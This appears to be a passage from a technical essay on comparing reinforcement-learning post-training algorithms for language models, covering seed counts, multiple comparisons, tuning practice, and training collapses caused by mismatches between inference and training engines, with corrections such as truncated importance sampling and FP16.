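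Selecting by the training reward is reasonable when the aim is to measure optimisation alone. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* does this by comparing algorithms with the best possible result. DPO's rearrangement of Ziegler and colleagues' formula expresses the reward in terms of the ideal policy. Averaging it over that policy's responses, then over the reference model's, and subtracting gives

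$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{opt}}}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \beta\left[\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{opt}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{opt}})\right]$$

The researchers estimated this limit from samples of the starting model, without training anything. They then tuned PPO and GRPO extensively on summarisation and a safety task, each with a learned reward model, and reported the best run of each. Both algorithms fell well short of the limit at every KL divergence tested, while best-of-n sampling came close to it. Errors in the reward model can't explain the shortfall, because the runs were scored on the same reward they were trained on. Hyperparameters outside the search might do better, but the shortfall is not specific to PPO.

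### Discarded failures and too few seeds

Dropping failed runs also distorts a comparison. If a setting scores 0.9 in nine runs out of ten and 0 in the tenth, its average is 0.81, but dropping the failed run raises it to 0.9. Even in their careful study, Adkins and colleagues excluded any combination of settings that diverged in more than 10% of runs, and averaged only the successful runs of the remaining combinations. Their sensitivity scores therefore leave out part of what makes an algorithm hard to tune.

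Repeated seeds are expensive. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ between two algorithms whose runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, each algorithm needs about

$$n = \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs. If $\sigma$ is 5 points, detecting a difference of 5 points takes 16 runs per algorithm, and detecting a difference of 2 points takes 98. A full grid with that many seeds is rarely affordable. It is cheaper to search with one or two seeds per setting and save most of the runs for the few settings that do best.

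Changing the seed doesn't always change the run. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found that a software fault had made supposedly different seeds produce identical results in all the experiments that used fixed training data. Li fixed the fault and reran experiments with models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Several of the 7-billion-parameter results still show no variation between seeds, so the extra seeds for those results probably add no information.

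Li also corrected for the number of comparisons. Among 20 versions of DPO with five seeds each, the best beat ordinary DPO by 4.1 points, with a p-value of 0.013. This is below the usual 0.05 threshold for a single test, but above the 0.0026 threshold Li used for 19 tests. Comparing 17 algorithms in pairs takes 136 tests. If all the algorithms were equally good, about seven of those tests would give p-values below 0.05 on average.

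Li criticises Spangher and colleagues for testing only one model size, because rankings can change with size. SimPO, a version of DPO without a reference model, came last of five methods on GSM8K at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion. But Li used the same learning rate, 1e-6, for every method and size, so SimPO's rise may partly reflect how well that rate suits it at each size.

### Changing one setting at a time

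Most tuning studies are much smaller than these. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025), a recent example, uses a verifiable reward to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With PPO, a higher learning rate raised accuracy faster and further but made it fluctuate more. Lian favours the lower rate, 1e-6, for its stability, though someone who could save the best checkpoint might reasonably prefer the higher one.

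Lian reports no repeated seeds, so some of the fluctuation attributed to the learning rate could be particular to one run. On GSM8K, PPO scored 50.3% and GRPO scored 50.8%. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points on the 1,319 test problems, so the half-point difference is too small to show which algorithm is better.

A sweep like this changes one setting and holds the others fixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends changing one setting per run. This helps find faults because it makes the effect of each change clear, but it can miss the best combination. Suppose PPO scores 60 with a learning rate of 1e-6 and a KL coefficient of 0.01. Raising only the learning rate to 1e-5 lowers the score to 40, and raising only the coefficient to 0.05 lowers it to 58. Raising both could still increase the score to 65 if the higher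 learning rate works only with the larger coefficient. The experimenter would never test that combination, so they would keep the original settings and might conclude that PPO can't tolerate the higher learning rate.

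## When a collapse comes from neither the reward nor the algorithm

A training run can also collapse because of the software that runs it. Large systems usually use two programs with the same weights. An inference engine such as vLLM generates the responses, and a training engine such as FSDP computes the gradients. Teams use a specialised inference engine because generation is slow. In a 32-billion-parameter setting studied by Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025), generation took about 70% of the training time.

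The two engines add the same numbers in different orders, and rounding can make the results differ. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a four-bit format that has no values between 2 and 3. Adding 0.5 and 0.5 and then 2 gives 3, but adding 0.5 and 2 first gives 2 after rounding, and adding the other 0.5 gives 2 again. The 16-bit formats common in training make much smaller errors, but these can build up over the enormous number of additions a language model performs.

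The engines can therefore assign different probabilities to the same token even when their weights are identical. Standard policy-gradient training assumes that the policy in its formula generated the responses. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed that this assumption can fail unnoticed, so that the model trains off-policy, on responses from a slightly different policy. With Qwen2.5-32B, one engine gave some tokens a probability of about 1 and the other gave them about 0. Changing vLLM to report its true sampling probabilities and to use higher precision in its final layer reduced the gap but didn't close it.

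Yao and colleagues corrected for the gap with truncated importance sampling (TIS), which multiplies each token's update by

$$w_t = \min\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{infer}}(y_t \mid s_t)},\; C\right)$$

Both probabilities are computed with the weights that generated the response. If the inference engine assigns a token a probability of 0.2 and the training engine assigns it 0.1, the token appears twice as often as it should, so its update is multiplied by one half. The cap $C$ stops a few tokens with very large ratios from dominating the update. TIS improved training in the 32-billion-parameter experiment.

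### Small differences over a long response

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so per-token differences between the engines compound. The table shows the resulting gap between the engines' probabilities for a whole response in two invented cases. In one, the training engine's probability is 0.1% higher for every token. In the other, the differences are independent across tokens, with a typical size of 1% in either direction.

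| Response length | 0.1% in the same direction | 1% in random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 53 tokens | 1.05 times | 1.08 times |
| 1,000 tokens | 2.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 8,000 tokens | about 3,000 times | 2.4 times |

The first row is the length of Huang and colleagues' summaries, and the last is a typical length limit in experiments on mathematical reasoning. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Precision* that the gradient error is at most a constant times the square of the response length. By that bound, the worst-case error for 8,000 tokens is about 23,000 times that for 53, although real errors may grow more slowly.

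The size of the gap also depends on the token. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write the ratio of the engines' probabilities as

$$\frac{p}{q} = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

where $p$ is the training engine's probability, $q$ is the inference engine's, and $\varepsilon$ is the difference between their log-odds. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the ratio is 1.006 for a token with $p = 0.99$ and 1.58 for one with $p = 0.1$. The engines therefore disagree most, in relative terms, about unlikely tokens. Yu and colleagues also found far more extreme values of $\varepsilon$ in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks it uses.

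### Changing the number format and keeping the reward

In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether rounding causes training to collapse. Most language-model training uses BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a huge range of values but coarsely, so the next number above 1 is 1.0078. FP16 covers a smaller range eight times more finely, so its next number above 1 is 1.00098. With FP16, the training and inference engines' log-probabilities for whole responses were about 24 times closer than with BF16.

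Qi and colleagues sampled 40 answers to each problem in the MATH dataset from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and kept the 1,460 problems that it solved 20 to 80% of the time. A sound algorithm should eventually train the model to solve nearly all of them. The reward came from checking answers. They made four updates from each batch of 64 problems, with eight responses per problem.

In BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% training accuracy in one software library and 84% in another, then collapsed. Adding TIS raised the peaks to 82% and 88%, but training still collapsed. *When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) introduces a stricter correction that discards any response whose overall probability ratio is too high. With this correction, training remained stable and reached 95%, but progress was slow. In FP16, training reached 99%, and even a plain policy gradient with importance weights beat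 every BF16 method.

FP16 also changes how accurately the training engine computes gradients, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate the mismatch. A further test kept training in BF16 and raised only the inference engine's precision, to 32 bits. The collapse disappeared, although generation was nearly three times slower. The higher precision probably didn't help by improving the responses, because the model scored similarly in all three formats before training.

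VeXact, an inference engine built to match the training engine exactly, allows a cleaner comparison. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learval via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared it with vLLM, using REINFORCE to train a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on maths problems. The training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280 with vLLM, but reached 0.753 with VeXact. In GRPO runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the reward stayed near 0.93 with VeXact, but fell to about 0.4 or almost zero with vLLM, depending on how the probability ratio was calculated. Two more seeds gave the same pattern.

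Each of these comparisons kept the reward and the algorithm's formula the same. Errors in a learned reward model can't explain the collapses, because the runs didn't use one, and any faults in the answer checker were present in the stable runs too. The formula alone can't explain them either, since it worked once the engines agreed. Someone who saw only the failed GRPO run could easily have blamed GRPO or its learning rate.

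### A run that FP16 did not save

Zhang and colleagues report a counterexample. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on maths problems with RLOO's advantages and one update per batch. Accuracy collapsed around step 300, as the mismatch grew. Switching to FP16 led to a similar collapse. Cutting the learning rate from 1e-6 to 1e-7 kept the mismatch low, so they argue that it depends partly on which weights training reaches. Response length had tripled by about step 110, well before the collapse. A schedule that used this surge to time the start of learning-rate decay stabilised training in both formats.

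This shows that FP16 is not always enough, but it does not establish what caused the collapse. A lower learning rate reduces many kinds of instability. A policy that is already failing might also generate unusual text on which the engines disagree more, so the mismatch could be a symptom as well as a cause. Repeating the run with exactly matched engines would help to identify the cause.

### Some algorithms tolerate the mismatch better

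Qi and colleagues' algorithms differed greatly in BF16 but were almost indistinguishable in FP16, which is an interaction between the optimiser and the software. The similarity in FP16 may partly be a ceiling effect, since no algorithm can exceed 100% on the training problems. Still, a ranking of the algorithms from the BF16 runs would largely have reflected how well each one tolerated the mismatch.

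One reason for the differences is how a program calculates PPO's probability ratio. The old probability in the denominator can be the value the inference engine recorded or one the training engine recalculates. If it is recalculated, every ratio starts at 1, so clipping can't detect a mismatch between the two engines. If the recorded value is used, a token that had probability 0.10 in the inference engine and 0.13 in the training engine starts with a ratio of 1.3, already beyond the usual limit of 1.2. *Rollout Correction*, part of the verl library's documentation, warns that many implementations wrongly ignore the policy that generated the data.

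*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same team, tested this choice on the 1,460 problems. A PPO variant that clipped relative to recalculated probabilities collapsed. The team's own method, DPPO, blocks updates that would move the policy further away when the distributions already differ too much. It trained stably with recorded probabilities but collapsed with recalculated ones.

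They also looked for the updates that caused the collapse. Starting from an unstable policy gradient, they blocked only updates that penalised a token whose probability was already at least 0.5 below its recorded value. This stabilised training, although at most 0.5% of updates had gaps that large. With a threshold of 0.8, which blocked fewer updates, training still collapsed.

However, using recorded probabilities does not fully solve the problem. The *VeXact* study's GRPO runs with vLLM still deteriorated when they used them. An update improves the policy as the training engine computes it, but the improvement may not carry over to the inference engine. Early in one run, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to the one implied by their advantages, compared with none under *VeXact*.

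Evidence on TIS is also mixed. It made training less stable in the trust-region study, but was the only importance-sampling correction that prevented collapse in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. DPPO also collapsed when Marek and Ryabinin added fixed random noise to the inference engine's weights, after about 160, 80 and 20 steps at three increasing noise levels.

The source of the mismatch may explain some of these disagreements. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separated rounding from staleness, which arises when the inference engine keeps using old weights after training has updated them. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on the Countdown number puzzle for 40 steps, three times per condition. One inference engine rounded to 8-bit numbers, and the other kept the initial weights throughout. The table gives test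 accuracy in per cent. The model started at 8.2% and reached 46.5% with ordinary 16-bit inference and up-to-date weights.

| Method | 8-bit inference | Stale weights |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, uncorrected | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| PPO clipping, recalculated probabilities | 26.2 | 0.0 |
| TIS | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centring | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| TIS with score centring | 46.0 | 32.0 |

Score centring, Marek and Ryabinin's method, subtracts the average push that the mismatch gives the policy. With 8-bit inference, it scored within 3 points of TIS, a gap too small for a test of 64 problems to resolve. With stale weights, its policy ended much further from the normally trained one. PPO clipping failed in both settings, but in Marek and Ryabinin's experiments it failed only under numerical errors, not with stale weights. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to their use of recalculated probabilities.

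### PPO with a learned reward model

Most of this evidence comes from long mathematical reasoning and from algorithms without a critic. The few results with PPO itself vary. The lecture *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as possibly negligible when PPO trained Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K's simple maths problems. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model on the same dataset, the largest gap in a token's probability was about 0.4 with normal inference and 1.0 with 8-bit inference.

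The trust-region study includes runs with a learned reward model on general chat prompts, in which DPPO raised the reward faster and further than GRPO did. But those runs varied the algorithm and not the mismatch, so they can't show how much the mismatch mattered.

There are reasons to expect a smaller effect in ordinary RLHF. Its responses are often shorter, and its KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts. The critic could help too. Marek and Ryabinin split the average update at a given point in a response into two parts:

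$$\mathbb{E}_q[A\,s] = \mathbb{E}_q[A]\;\mathbb{E}_q[s] + \text{Cov}_q(A, s)$$

Here $q$ is the inference engine's distribution over the next token, $A$ is the advantage and $s$ is the gradient of the training engine's log-probability. The covariance carries the information about which tokens are better. The first part, called drift, is zero when the engines agree. When they disagree, a constant reward can push the policy systematically, even without critic errors. A perfect critic would remove the drift by making the average advantage zero at every point, but a real critic would leave some of it, in proportion to its errors.

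By the same equation, a mismatch between engines would not, without clipping, push training on random rewards in any direction on average. When rewards are coin flips, GRPO's advantages average zero and are independent of the tokens, so both parts of the equation are zero.

Whether the mismatch matters in a particular PPO run is a question for measurement. These records would help to answer it:

- The mean and largest difference between the engines' probabilities for the same tokens and weights, broken down by response length. The mean alone can hide a few extreme tokens.
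- The training engine's probabilities at the weights that generated the responses. Li and colleagues use these to separate numerical differences from staleness.
- The effective sample size, which the training library swift's *training inference mismatch* page defines as $1/\mathbb{E}[(w/\mathbb{E}[w])^2]$ for importance weights $w$. If 99 responses have weight 1 and one has weight 50, it is 0.085, so the batch is worth fewer than nine equally weighted responses.
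- The learned reward, an independent quality score, the critic's error and the response length at each checkpoint. These show whether the mismatch grew before or after the other signs of trouble.

The usual KL estimates are not enough to diagnose a collapse. In the *VeXact* study, KL estimates based on recalculated probabilities stayed almost flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling. The direction of the learned reward is more informative. If it keeps rising while independent quality scores fall, the policy is probably exploiting the reward model. If the learned reward collapses, the optimiser or the software is a likelier cause.

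Rerunning training from a checkpoint saved before the collapse can test whether the software caused it. The experimenter keeps the reward model, critic, prompts and PPO settings, and replaces only the inference engine, using one that is matched to the trainer or has higher precision. If runs with the original engine collapse across several seeds and runs with the replacement don't, the mismatch between inference engine and trainer is a necessary part of the cause in that run. If both sets of runs collapse, the reward model and PPO settings remain the most likely causes.
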